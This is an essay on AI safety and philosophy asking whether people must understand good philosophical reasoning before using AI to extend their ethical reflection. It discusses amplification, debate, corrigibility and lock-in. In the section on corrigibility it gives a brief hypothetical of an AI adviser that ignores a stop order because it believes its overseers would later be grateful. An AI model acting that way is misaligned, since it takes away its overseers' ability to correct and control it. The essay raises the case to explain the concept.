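# Should Metaphilosophy Research Come Before Reliance on AI-Assisted Reflection?

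## The question and the ideas it depends on

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how people should do it. AI safety researchers, who work on keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, disagree about when this study has to happen. Some think people should understand what makes philosophical reasoning good before they let AI systems extend their thinking about ethics and other unsettled questions. Others think this understanding can wait until AI systems can help develop it.

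Suppose a council of governments has to decide who may settle other star systems. One draft rule permanently gives each system to whoever reaches it first. The council asks its AI adviser, which can do a year of staff work in an afternoon, whether to adopt the rule. The answer depends partly on engineering and economics, and partly on ethical questions, such as whether a galaxy with far more people in it is better for that reason alone, or whether minds that run on computers would have moral claims of their own. Philosophers have no agreed way to settle either question, and once the ships have left, nobody can call them back to amend the rule. Should the council work out how to reason well about such questions before it relies on the adviser, or should it ask the adviser to help work that out?

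The council is invented, but Joe Carlsmith raises the same worry in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He names early decisions about space colonisation among those where a wrong answer could become permanent, with catastrophic results. In June 2026 Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed Wei Dai on whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future. Dai, a computer engineer who became known for his work in cryptography, has pressed this question longer than anyone else.

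### Two senses of metaphilosophy

Academic philosophers use the word "metaphilosophy" broadly. Morris Lazerowitz, who claimed to have coined it around 1940, used it to mean the investigation of the nature of philosophy. Terry Bynum and Richard Reese adopted the same definition when they founded the journal *Metaphilosophy* in 1970, and a central aim of the journal was to explain why philosophy has no uncontested claims or arguments. Shan (2022), in *The unexamined philosophy is not worth doing*, describes the field as the study of philosophy's nature, value, methods and development, with the practical aim of helping philosophers do good philosophy. People in the field disagree about whether philosophy makes progress at all, and about whether it should aim at knowledge or at something more modest, such as positions that survive examination.

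Dai keeps that practical aim and drops most of the rest. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), he asked what philosophy is, how people practise it and how they should program an AI to do it. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he wrote that success would require people to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning. In the discussion below *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he said he wanted to know what people are really doing, or should be doing, when they do philosophy. The "should" matters because a complete psychology of how philosophers reach their conclusions would not by itself tell the council which conclusions to trust. So in this debate metaphilosophy mainly means a theory of what makes philosophical reasoning good. Whether anyone must write that theory into an AI (a "white-box" approach) is a separate question.

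Philosophical competence, which such a theory would explain, is the ability to reason about questions that have no agreed method of settlement, and to do so well enough to avoid irreversible mistakes. A person, an institution or an AI can have it without getting every question right. A council would have shown some competence if it could not say whether a fuller galaxy is a better one, but saw that the question was open and declined to make the rule permanent. Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's ability to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection from its disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the ability by default, and worries more about the disposition.

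### Amplified reflection and two designs for it

Amplified reflection is human deliberation about values and other hard questions, made faster, deeper or more extensive by AI. A person does a little of it when she spends an evening testing her views on animal welfare against a chatbot's objections. The council could do much more by having thousands of copies of its adviser work through the literature on population ethics and reading their report a week later. AI researchers have two standard designs for getting trustworthy answers out of more machine reasoning than a person could check. They intended both for training AI on tasks too hard for a human to judge directly, but amplified reflection might also follow them.

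*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a human, H, trains an AI system, X. H breaks a question Q into subquestions, copies of X answer those, and H combines the subanswers into an answer A. X then learns to produce A directly from Q. Amp(X) denotes H working together with the copies. At each stage Amp(X) does somewhat better than X alone, so X always has something better to imitate, and every improvement in X improves Amp(X). If each question splits into ten, six levels of splitting produce a million small questions at the lowest level. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which Amp(X) also inspects X from time to time during training.

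Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A system trained this way learned them almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training took tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written algorithm took the place of the human, and the researchers said their results don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks. Nobody has shown that the question about the fuller galaxy can be split into easier pieces.

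No outside measure of a good answer exists, so X learns what counts as one from how H divides questions and weighs the subanswers. H's judgements in doing this usually mix facts with values. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) treats this dependence on H as the source of the method's safety, because everything the stronger AI can do originates in human supervision. X can therefore learn H's bad habits of reasoning as well as the good ones.

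The other design is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. AI systems are trained on a game in which two of them answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and each system tries only to win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

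Irving and colleagues use an arithmetic example to show how a weak judge might settle a question she could not work out herself. A debater states how many prime numbers there are below some large number, and then gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The debater then splits that half, and the opponent points again. With a range of about a million numbers, twenty rounds narrow the disagreement to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. With perfect play, a judge limited to quick computation (polynomial time) can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge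 who sees one proposed answer, with no opponent to attack it, can only handle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check.

They offered the theorem as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms, and said experiments would have to show whether debate works with real people. Their small test used a classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate between two agents over which pixels to reveal raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Eight years later, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports trials on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. Human judges became more accurate after hearing the debates. When weaker language models were the judges, the effects ranged from significant improvement to decline.

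Theorists have also kept working on the rules of debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol with worst-case guarantees for problems that are sufficiently stable, roughly those whose answer does not flip when the underlying human judgements shift slightly. Nobody knows whether population ethics is stable in that sense. All the experiments used questions with known answers, because measuring accuracy requires them. A debate over the settlement rule could narrow in the same way as the one about primes, but it would end in a judgement about value, which nobody can check the way they can check whether a number is prime.

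### Alignment, corrigibility and lock-in

An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user or overseer wants, even if the AI fails or what they want is wrong. If the council wants a first-come rule because it has reasoned badly about future people, an intent-aligned adviser may still help it write one.

A corrigible AI accepts correction and shutdown, and helps its overseers stay informed and in control. If the council changes its mind halfway through the drafting, a corrigible adviser stops, reports what it has done and makes the work easy to undo. Corrigibility overlaps with intent alignment, but they differ. An adviser could sincerely try to give the council what it wants and still ignore an order to stop because it believes the council would be grateful later. Dai lists corrigibility as one of five routes by which AI might go well despite hard philosophical problems. On that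 route, some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs keep them safe until they eventually do.

Lock-in is a state in which nobody can correct a mistaken value, belief or institution any longer. Most philosophical mistakes do not lead to lock-in. Carlsmith observes that people get philosophical issues wrong all the time and carry on, and he counts such errors as existentially harmful only when they lead more permanently down the wrong path. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued against aiming for any specific utopia because people do not know enough about what the best future would be. Someone who fears lock-in can still favor relying on AI. Matthew Adelstein, who writes about ethics and the long-run future, told Forethought that locking in current human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale. He wants people to build AIs that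 they trust to do reflective moral philosophy, and he thinks handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely way to reach a great future.

The long reflection is a proposed period of deliberation before humanity makes irreversible choices. In Dai's 2019 summary, everyone coordinates to halt technological progress some time after AI but before space colonisation, and humans then spend thousands or millions of years on philosophical problems, perhaps with help from AIs. Toby Ord, who set out the idea in *The Precipice*, later clarified in a reply to Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) that he meant it to come before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and ideally to last thousands of years. In his version, it would delay radical steps such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, but not every new technology, and people could use narrower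 tools such as theorem provers in the meantime. A council that followed Ord would not adopt a settlement rule yet. Dai's post proposes the name in its title instead and is more pessimistic. He thinks that people need more than time because they are bad at philosophy and mostly do not realise it, and that a long process would have to repair such flaws before they could safely do anything drastic.

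### The two positions

Supporters of the research-first position think people should make substantial progress in metaphilosophy before relying on amplified reflection. In their view, the council should wait to act on its adviser's ethics until people understand good philosophical reasoning well enough to tell whether the adviser is doing it.

Supporters of deferral hold that people can leave philosophical questions, including metaphilosophical ones, until they can deliberate with the help of corrigible AI. On this view, the council should first make sure that its adviser accepts correction, then work on the ethics with it.

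Dai is the best-known advocate of doing the research first. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued at length for deferral in a discussion with him in the comments on the 2019 post, but they disagreed less than this suggests. Shah was most optimistic about corrigibility, but he called himself very uncertain and said that the philosophical problem could benefit from more thought. Dai replied that he had nothing against work on corrigibility and mainly objected to endorsements strong enough to discourage people from exploring anything else. Carlsmith denies that anyone must solve the great philosophical questions now, or even know what procedure would solve them, but he wants careful effort to go into building AIs that do philosophy well. Other mixed views reflect a division of labour. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) describes an acquaintance of Dai's who considers the subject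 important and too neglected but works on intent alignment because their comparative advantage is there.

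## What would count as solving metaphilosophy

Under the research-first position, people would wait for progress in metaphilosophy, and how much they would give up by waiting depends on how much progress would be enough. The council from the settlement example could ask its researchers for a description of how people do philosophy, a standard that separates good philosophy from bad, or an algorithm that does philosophy well. Each is harder than the one before, and people who talk about "solving metaphilosophy" do not always say which they mean.

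### A description, a standard and an algorithm

A description of how philosophers reason would cover which problems they take up, what kinds of argument they use and what changes their minds. Historians and psychologists could check it like any other account of human behaviour, but the description would not settle which philosophers are right. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one holding $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Some philosophers take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always get the $1 million. Others take both, because the contents are already fixed and the open box adds $1,000 either way. A perfect description would include both arguments, but a player who had read it would still have to decide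 which one to follow.

A standard would help her because it would let someone judge a piece of philosophical reasoning without knowing beforehand where it ought to end up, much as a reader who could never have found a proof can still check one. Council staff could use it to check the adviser's report on fuller galaxies. Even a partial standard, which people could use to identify some bad arguments but not to judge the rest, would be worth having before a permanent decision. Dai wants at least this much, partly because people who accepted a theory of good philosophical reasoning would have a reason to trust an AI that followed it.

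An algorithm would work through a philosophical question step by step. People can have a standard for judging answers without having an algorithm, just as they can know how to check a proof without knowing how to find one. A program that imitates a philosopher would be an algorithm, but it would produce arguments even if nobody had a standard for telling whether they were good. The council would want both an algorithm and grounds for trusting it. Thane Ruthenis asks for both in AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* (2024). He looks for definitions precise enough to guide people in doing philosophy and in judging whether an attempt succeeded, and he offers a tentative algorithm.

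A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* sketched what a full solution might look like. In it, a community of philosophers with great technical skill makes large progress on many separate problems. It discovers "generators", procedures that yield many of those solutions when translated from one field to another, for example by restating a problem in one of several standard forms and solving that. It also finds philosophical reasons to expect the generators to work on problems nobody has studied yet. This last step matters most, because a procedure that only reproduced known answers might have those answers built into it.

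On this view, people would have to solve a good deal of philosophy before they could solve metaphilosophy, so metaphilosophy would not be a shortcut. Dai replied that his position was close to the commenter's but that he gave more weight to other routes. A general class of problems may be easier to understand than one member of it. For instance, if programmers gave an AI a good decision theory, it could settle a complicated decision that they barely understood.

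### Questions without a method

Whether a standard or an algorithm is possible depends on what philosophy is, and *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* gives seven overlapping characterisations. Dai starts with the idea that philosophy is what people do when they try to answer confusing questions, or questions for which they have no other established method. Taken as a definition, this makes a solution seem contradictory, because a question stops being philosophy once it has a method. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), a post on whether AI could do philosophy as readily as science, asked what it would mean to develop a system for philosophy if philosophy is the pursuit of truth where all known methods fail.

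The contradiction disappears if people already have some general way of approaching such questions but cannot yet explain it. Dai thinks they do, and he contrasts people with machine learning systems, which tend to extrapolate almost at random when an input is unlike their training data. People can sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar and feel confused instead of confidently applying old habits. His examples are whether one person's torture is worse than a vast number of people each getting a speck of dust in the eye, and whether insects or learning algorithms deserve moral concern. He suggests that people can then reason philosophically and potentially extend their views in a principled or even correct way.

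Another commenter gave a simpler explanation of the confusion. Someone who has seen a coin land heads a thousand times is nearly certain that it always will. A single tail spreads her belief over more hypotheses, and she feels this as confusion, which signals that she should explore before betting again. This explains the feeling well enough, but it explains much less of what the council has to do next. The council has no agreed rule for weighing evidence about the value of a fuller galaxy, as she does for her hypotheses about the coin.

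Dai also describes philosophy as a slow and perhaps fully general way of solving problems, though he suggests it is fully general only because he sees no reason to think otherwise. A person can spend a lifetime on one philosophical problem without gaining much confidence in an answer. It therefore makes sense to use philosophy to develop methods, then use those methods to solve individual problems. Dai finds this pattern in history. Philosophers stopped trying to answer each scientific question and worked out how science should proceed. They also developed logic for mathematics and decision theory for decisions. Metaphilosophy would likewise develop methods for philosophy itself.

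In the same discussion, a critic denied that philosophy answers anything, arguing that philosophers are good at asking questions and at narrowing big ones until a science can work on them, but terrible at finding answers. If that is right, solving metaphilosophy would give the council sharper questions but no way to settle the one about the fuller galaxy, because no science is ready to take it over. Someone else objected that philosophers propose answers all the time and fail only to convince one another, in which case a standard is what they need.

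### Answers that may still change

Philosophy as people traditionally practise it looks to Dai like an endless debate. The debate about primes that Irving and colleagues described, by contrast, ended after twenty rounds. In mathematics, a proof ends the argument, perhaps after another round or two to find and repair flaws. Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds would settle every philosophical problem. One commenter suggested this might be because mathematicians agree on a small set of permitted steps that are quick to check, while philosophers have no such set. Any step in a philosophical argument may therefore meet an objection that nobody has thought of, that objection may fall to another, and each round adds only one more layer. Philosophers can still make progress if they are good at predicting which arguments will hold up, but they never get certainty.

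Dai's most exact comparison is with the general Turing machine, a kind of abstract computer that he credits to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, follows fixed rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape, and when it stops, the tape holds its answer. A general Turing machine may also edit what it has already written. It counts as solving a problem even if it runs forever, as long as it makes only finitely many edits and the final version is correct.

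The halting problem shows what a machine can gain from being able to revise its output. The task is to decide, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary machine can do this for every program. A general Turing machine can do it by printing "does not halt" at once, then running the program one step at a time and changing the answer to "halts" if the program stops. It makes at most one edit, and its final answer is always right.

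Suppose the program searches for four positive whole numbers whose fifth powers add up to another fifth power, and stops if it finds them. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that no such numbers exist. The machine prints "does not halt", and for a long time the search bears Euler out. Then it reaches the example that two mathematicians found by computer in 1966:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

If the answer changes to "halts", an observer knows it is final. If it still reads "does not halt", she can't tell from the tape whether it will change. She also has no general way to calculate how many steps to wait before "does not halt" is certain to stay. If she did, an ordinary machine could run any program for that many steps, read off the answer and stop. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.

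Philosophy is similar, because people keep revising their views as they meet new arguments and never quite know when they have reached a correct one. By one commenter's count, philosophers accepted for 2,300 years that knowledge is justified true belief. Then Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In a related case, a person reads the right time off a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, but it seems wrong to call it knowledge. If the council's adviser works like this, a permanent settlement rule locks in whatever answer the adviser happens to have reached on the day of the vote.

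The comparison with the halting machine is too optimistic in one respect. The machine is certain to end up with the right answer, but nobody has shown that philosophical debate will settle down at all, let alone on the truth. The comparison is also too pessimistic, because Turing's result rules out only a method that works for every program. People can often prove that a particular program runs forever, for instance because it contains a loop with no exit, and anyone with the proof can stop watching the tape. Similarly, a partial theory of philosophical reasoning might show that some answers are safe to act on and leave the others open.

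### White-box and black-box approaches

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai asks what people would do if they had one machine of this kind and no other way to solve some very important problems. They would try to find out how it worked and make copies. If they failed, they would put layers of protection around it and let it run. These responses correspond to two approaches to philosophy that Dai distinguishes. In a white-box approach, people understand how to do philosophy well enough to write it down and program an AI from that account. In a black-box approach, no one has such an account, and the AI relies on human philosophers.

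An AI that took its ultimate goals from simulated people living in a safe virtual environment would be a black-box design. Dai also described a version without simulation, in which leading AI researchers, philosophers and others would work in a safe and productive place, under no time pressure, and could hand parts of the work to other reasoning processes. Their hosts would not need an algorithm for philosophy, but they would have to choose the participants and, as Dai notes, find the right rules of social interaction. Doing either well requires at least a rough standard for what makes philosophical discussion go well or badly.

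Many designs fall between the two. Dai splits philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and updating a hidden mental state that changes how a person does both. Engineers could train a model to imitate human evaluation, then use ordinary search to look for the arguments it scores highest. This design would be partly white-box, because engineers would write the search themselves while the model would learn evaluation from people. Dai thinks it has some chance of working, but he sees no basis for confidence that engineers can safely leave out the proposing and updating, and he doubts that AI can learn those parts from human examples.

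Another mixed proposal came from a commenter who did not see how anyone could know they had solved metaphilosophy. The commenter suggested building a series of improving models of philosophical reasoning and testing each against the others and against human reasoning not used to build it. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could take an action that most of the models rated acceptable. The models could give different answers as long as they agreed that accepting the answer would not be a disaster. Dai thought this could succeed but called it much riskier than understanding philosophy directly or protecting the people who do it. Every model might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that the builders would not know to test.

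His objection is sound, but it also applies to a white-box theory, which might handle every known problem and still fail on a kind that nobody had thought of. A theory would do better than a collection of models only if it explained why its methods work and where they stop working, as the commenter who proposed generators required.

### What mathematics and science have

Dai's main evidence that people understand philosophy poorly is a comparison with mathematics and science. Mathematicians have formal logic, which defines the permitted steps between statements, and set theory, which provides a short list of axioms about collections of objects that imply nearly all ordinary mathematics. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or the result of a permitted step from earlier statements, and a computer can check it line by line.

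Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, does something comparable for prediction. It turns two maxims of scientific practice, to fit the evidence and to prefer simple explanations, into a calculation. The method starts with every computer program that might be generating the observations and gives a program L bits long a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It discards the programs whose output contradicts the data so far, then combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights. After the sequence 0101010101, the program "repeat 01" has more weight than one that prints those ten digits and then switches to all zeros, because the switch takes extra instructions. If those instructions need 20 bits, the simpler program has about a million times the weight.

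Both formalisations are incomplete, and Dai calls them very far from perfect. Kurt Gödel proved that axioms of this sort, if they are consistent, can neither prove nor disprove some statements about whole numbers. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because it would have to know which programs will ever produce more output, which is the halting problem again. A computer can only keep improving its estimate, without learning how far off it still is. But Dai argues that philosophy has nothing even remotely similar to these formalisations. He has challenged anyone who regards philosophy as a science to come up with its version of Solomonoff induction.

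These formalisations mostly provide a standard. Set theory and logic determine whether a proof is valid, but they offer little help in finding one or in choosing which theorems are worth proving. Solomonoff induction defines an ideal predictor that nobody can build. If Dai would accept a similar standard for philosophy, he is asking for much less than a working algorithm, and the research-first position becomes easier to satisfy.

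The comparison shows less about whether people need the formalisation before they can do the work well. Mathematicians proved theorems for more than two thousand years before modern set theory, and physicists got from Newton's laws to quantum mechanics before Solomonoff formalised induction. They managed this because they could check results in other ways, by recalculating or repeating experiments. Philosophers have far weaker checks, so they might need an explicit theory more than mathematicians did. That would be a reason to want one, but the history of science can't show that the theory has to come first.

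### Is philosophy an ordinary science?

Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, argues in a 2025 paper that philosophical thought and talk differ from other thought and talk much less than many philosophers suppose. He wrote *Doing Philosophy* partly to explain and illustrate these similarities, and in a published exchange with Collins and colleagues he described the book as provocative but sincere.

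*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* collects Williamson's claims that bear on AI. Williamson holds that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural science. It differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and theoretical physics may be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. Philosophers seek knowledge by methods that are not starkly different from those of other researchers, and they make progress through the small contributions of thousands of people, some great and some mediocre, without needing a series of lone visionaries. Williamson defends this view mostly by taking alleged differences between philosophy and the sciences and arguing that each one misdescribes philosophy, misdescribes the sciences, or is too slight to matter.

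The post argues that, if he is right, anyone who can build AIs to automate the natural and formal sciences can also build AIs to automate philosophy. The methods overlap heavily, so a system that can use one set should be able to use the other. And if progress comes in small steps, many copies of an AI can work on different parts of a problem at once, as the council's adviser might. But thousands of mediocre contributions add up to knowledge only if someone can sort the sound ones from the rest, and the council lacks the standard it would need to do that.

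Dai argued in 2023 that people understand the philosophy of science much better than metaphilosophy, and that science and philosophy, at least on the surface, make progress by different methods. He would find it suspicious if the same AI techniques happened to work equally well for both. The first comment below the post extends his argument. People understand the nature of mathematics and science, so they can formalise them, make faster progress in them and make AI better at them. If philosophy is just another science, why do people understand its nature so much less well?

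Someone on Williamson's side could answer that people call a question "philosophy" only until they learn how to handle it. Philosophers once studied physics and logic too, and each became its own field when its methods improved. The lag would then result from how questions are classified, rather than from anything peculiar to philosophical reasoning. This is a fair defence of Williamson's classification, but it should not reassure the council much. The questions about fuller galaxies and digital minds are still part of philosophy, and success on problems that are now handled in other fields is weak evidence about them.

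In the same discussion, another commenter agreed that philosophy should be able to advance like any other science but thought people get stuck in wrong answers more easily there, because contradictions are harder to spot than in mathematics and evidence can't correct a hypothesis that nobody can test. This difference matters more directly for automation than whether philosophy is called a science. The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson, but is not confident and mainly wanted to circulate the opposing view.

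Williamson has also proposed something close to a standard. *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better* (2025), the abstract of a talk about his methodology, lists his recommendations that philosophers prefer precision and rigour to depth and profundity, build formal models that make testable predictions where they can, and accept constraints from other disciplines and from scientific norms. The speaker finds much to appreciate in this as at least one fruitful way to pursue philosophical questions, but disagrees with Williamson's understanding of good method. His recommendations would give the council only a partial standard. Staff could use them to reject a vague or confused report. But suppose the adviser submits two reports, one ranking galaxies by the total well-being in them and the other by the average. Both reports are precise, they recommend different settlement rules, and no experiment favours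 either.

Williamson's 2025 paper also complicates any plan to finish metaphilosophy first. He describes how disputes about features of philosophical practice led him to general facts about human thinking. He had to understand those facts philosophically, and they could then give reasons to change the practice he had started from. If metaphilosophy and philosophy correct each other in this way, people should expect to revise any standard as they use it. The research-first position is compatible with this, since it requires substantial progress, not a completed theory, but its supporters would have to judge when the standard was good enough to rely on.

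Ludwig Wittgenstein thought philosophers should clarify language and dissolve confusions rather than build general theories. Williamson disagrees. He thinks epistemologists study knowledge itself, just as ornithologists study birds and not the word "bird". One commenter has argued that if Wittgenstein was right, AI might already be close to the best human philosophers, because language models are good at clarifying and criticising prose and companies have strong reasons to keep improving them at it. On Wittgenstein's view, a solution to metaphilosophy would be modest, perhaps a reliable way to tell whether a person's confusion had gone.

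Some of the council's trouble may be verbal. Its members may have been using "a better galaxy" to mean both better for the people in it and better to have brought about. Once they clear that up, they still have to adopt the rule or reject it, and people who agree on what every word means can disagree about that. An adviser could also remove someone's confusion by talking her into a mistake, and she would feel just as relieved as if she had been led to the right answer.

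### Perhaps there is nothing to solve

Connor Leahy, who led the AI company Conjecture, questioned the assumption, shared by everyone discussed so far, that some ways of doing philosophy are correct or at least better than others. In a 2023 comment on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he said he was not sure that people who use the word "metaphilosophy" are referring to anything coherent. He found it plausible that humans just make things up from their prior beliefs and surroundings, and that there is no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences.

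He left the opposite possibility open, giving computation as an example of a subject where people discovered correct ways to think. In the 1930s Turing, Alonzo Church and others defined computation in very different terms, and their definitions turned out to cover exactly the same problems. If several groups independently worked out what makes philosophical reasoning good and their accounts proved equivalent, that would be some evidence that they had found something real. Agreement among groups that had learned from the same philosophers would be much weaker evidence.

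Leahy still thought some philosophy was better than other philosophy. He compared it with the optimisers that engineers use to train neural networks. None is best for every problem, but some are better at solving the problems people care about. He likewise wanted philosophy that was better at solving the problems he cared about, and he did not mind if someone called that choice of problems arbitrary. M. Y. Zuo, another commenter, replied that nobody can even say which problems people care about without already assuming some metaphilosophy. This may not trouble one person who knows what he cares about, but it is a bigger difficulty for the council, whose disagreements are partly about which problems matter.

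Dai accepted that Leahy could be right. He had considered the idea himself and wished more people would study it. Another commenter suspected that Dai overestimates the difficulty of metaphilosophy because he confuses being uncertain about a question that has an objective answer with being undecided between incompatible ways of reasoning, none of which is the right one. The two feel alike, but more inquiry helps with uncertainty, whereas someone who is undecided has to choose.

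One commenter replied that Leahy's objection makes the work more urgent, because if philosophy has no correct method, people can't count on a smarter AI to discover it for them. They have to work out which approaches they endorse before they delegate to agents smarter than themselves. The commenter added that mainstream research on intent alignment did not seem to address this task, and warned against stretching the term to cover it merely to justify work already under way. Leahy called this "not an unreasonable position". He expected that the best way to get there was to improve global coordination and how people form beliefs, but he thought time for that was running out, so his first priority was gaining more time.

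The reply establishes less than it may seem to. If the council delegates to an AI whose approach its members would reject, and they can still notice this and replace the AI, they lose little besides time. The urgency comes from cases where they can't, either because the AI has helped them do something irreversible or because working with it has changed what they endorse. In the second case they might later approve of the result, and with no correct method to appeal to, nobody could call that approval mistaken except by the standards they held before.

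On Leahy's view, the council's researchers would therefore still have work to do. They would have to find out which ways of reasoning the members accept after considering the alternatives, and where the members' answers conflict, instead of looking for a theory that is true regardless of what anyone thinks of it. A member who trusts precise models and one who trusts strong intuitions about particular cases might each have a consistent view, but they would still have to agree on what to tell the adviser.

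## The case for doing metaphilosophy first

Dai gives his main reasons for working on metaphilosophy before relying on AI in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* and in a later post, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024). He did not set them out as a formal argument, but they come down to five claims:

1. A good long-run future depends on right answers to several hard philosophical questions.
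2. Some wrong answers would become permanent.
3. Any procedure for reflecting on these questions already assumes something about how to reason.
4. People often fail to recognise good philosophy, so they cannot check an AI's philosophical conclusions without a standard.
5. People therefore need such a standard before they rely on AI to extend their reflection.

The last claim is stronger than Dai's 2019 conclusion. He argued that philosophical difficulty makes a good outcome from AI harder to achieve, because something could easily go wrong on every route he knew of.

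### Five ways for AI to go right

Dai asked how people could get the philosophy right, assuming that everything else about the AI goes well. He first thought of three ways. Other people proposed two more, the long reflection and corrigible AI, which made him slightly more optimistic.

| Route | Does it need a theory of good philosophy first? |
|---|---|
| People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI | No, but they have to know that their answers are right |
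| People solve metaphilosophy and program an AI to solve the problems from that | Yes |
| The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulated humans | No, but someone has to choose the humans |
| Humanity holds a long reflection before space colonisation | No, people can develop one along the way |
| Corrigible AIs protect users who care about philosophy until the problems are solved | No, but bad philosophy must not cause a disaster in the meantime |

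Only one of the five approaches needs the theory at the start. Defenders of the research-first position must therefore show that the other four are hopeless, or too dangerous without a theory. Dai thinks competition, coordination failures and flawed human judgement threaten them all.

Solving everything in advance looks nearly hopeless. The settlement rule alone would require the council to resolve population ethics and the moral status of digital minds. A theory would make the remaining three safer, for example by helping people choose whom an AI should learn from or notice that a long reflection had gone wrong. That is a good reason to begin the research early, but it doesn't show that everyone should wait for the results.

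### How many answers have to be right

The important questions go well beyond population ethics. Dai often imagines an otherwise aligned superintelligent AI that must quickly decide how to bargain with rivals, what to do about threats, how to modify itself, and whether to grant a request that may conflict with its user's real values. The user may be no better at philosophy than the AI. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he wrote that if wrong philosophical ideas guided a powerful AI, they would probably cause astronomical waste, meaning the loss of most of the good the universe could have contained.

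He doesn't say how many questions matter, but a simple calculation shows why the number is important. Suppose there are ten, the future goes well only if people get all of them right, and they answer each one correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance of ten right answers is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Philosophers would be delighted with a 90% success rate, but at that rate people would get at least one of ten questions wrong about two times in three. To have a 90% chance of getting all ten right, they would need to be about 99% reliable on each.

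The answers are unlikely to be independent, though. In the extreme case, people who get one question right get them all right, and the chance of ten right answers is 90%. In an intermediate case, suppose there is an 80% chance that people become good at philosophy in general and answer each question correctly with probability 0.98, and a 20% chance that they stay poor at it and answer each correctly with probability 0.58. The average probability of a right answer to any single question is still 0.9, but the chance of ten right answers rises to about 65%.

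Correlation between the answers makes the outlook less bleak, but it also strengthens Dai's case for metaphilosophy. If one general skill determines most of the answers, improving that skill can improve them all at once. If the answers were independent, the council might do better to hire ten teams and give each its own question.

The calculation also assigns no value to getting nine answers out of ten right. If the answers are independent, people get at least eight right 93% of the time, and if the value of the future were proportional to the number of right answers, they could expect 90% of it. But a wrong answer to some questions could lose most of the value on its own. If the council settles the galaxies with digital minds that turn out to feel nothing, it may gain little from having answered the other nine questions correctly.

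Finally, people may correct some mistakes before the consequences become permanent. If they correct half, their reliability on each question rises to 95% and their chance of getting all ten right rises to about 60%. If they correct nine in ten, that chance is about 90%. Correcting mistakes can therefore do as much good as a large improvement in philosophy.

Forethought also asked Dai whether a good future requires people to converge on philosophical views, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. The council could let different groups run different star systems by their own ethics, so that a mistake about population ethics would spoil only some of them. The council would still need to decide who may found a group and whether digital minds can belong to one.

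### Mistakes nobody can reverse

A critic of the 2024 post asked why philosophy deserves special attention, since an AI could also propose economic policies that look good but are bad. The critic thought researchers should work on the general problem of training AI to be honest, corrigible and competent. Dai replied that people can probably recover from bad economic policies, so these do not pose a high existential risk (a risk of permanently destroying humanity's future).

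Economic mistakes also tend to be easier to notice than philosophical ones. If a government caps the price of bread too low, shops run out, and the government can lift the cap. But a civilisation that filled its galaxies with minds that feel nothing might never see a sign that anything was wrong.

But economic policies can also be permanent. The first-come settlement rule, which allocates property, would be one. And as Carlsmith pointed out, most philosophical errors do no lasting harm. Dai's reply is therefore a reason for special care with irreversible decisions, and philosophy matters here because so many of those decisions depend on it.

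The same critic doubted that humanity would ever tell its AIs to "solve ethics" and then carry out whatever they came up with. Dai gave an example in which nobody does this, but many people use technology to lock in their values permanently, perhaps to show loyalty to a religion or an ideology. He worries more broadly that technology will keep advancing faster than the wisdom to handle it, and he thinks AI-generated persuasion could make matters worse. The loyalty example is plausible, but metaphilosophy might not prevent it. Someone who locks in her values to prove her faith is not looking for the best argument, and a theory of good reasoning would probably influence her only if her community already respected it.

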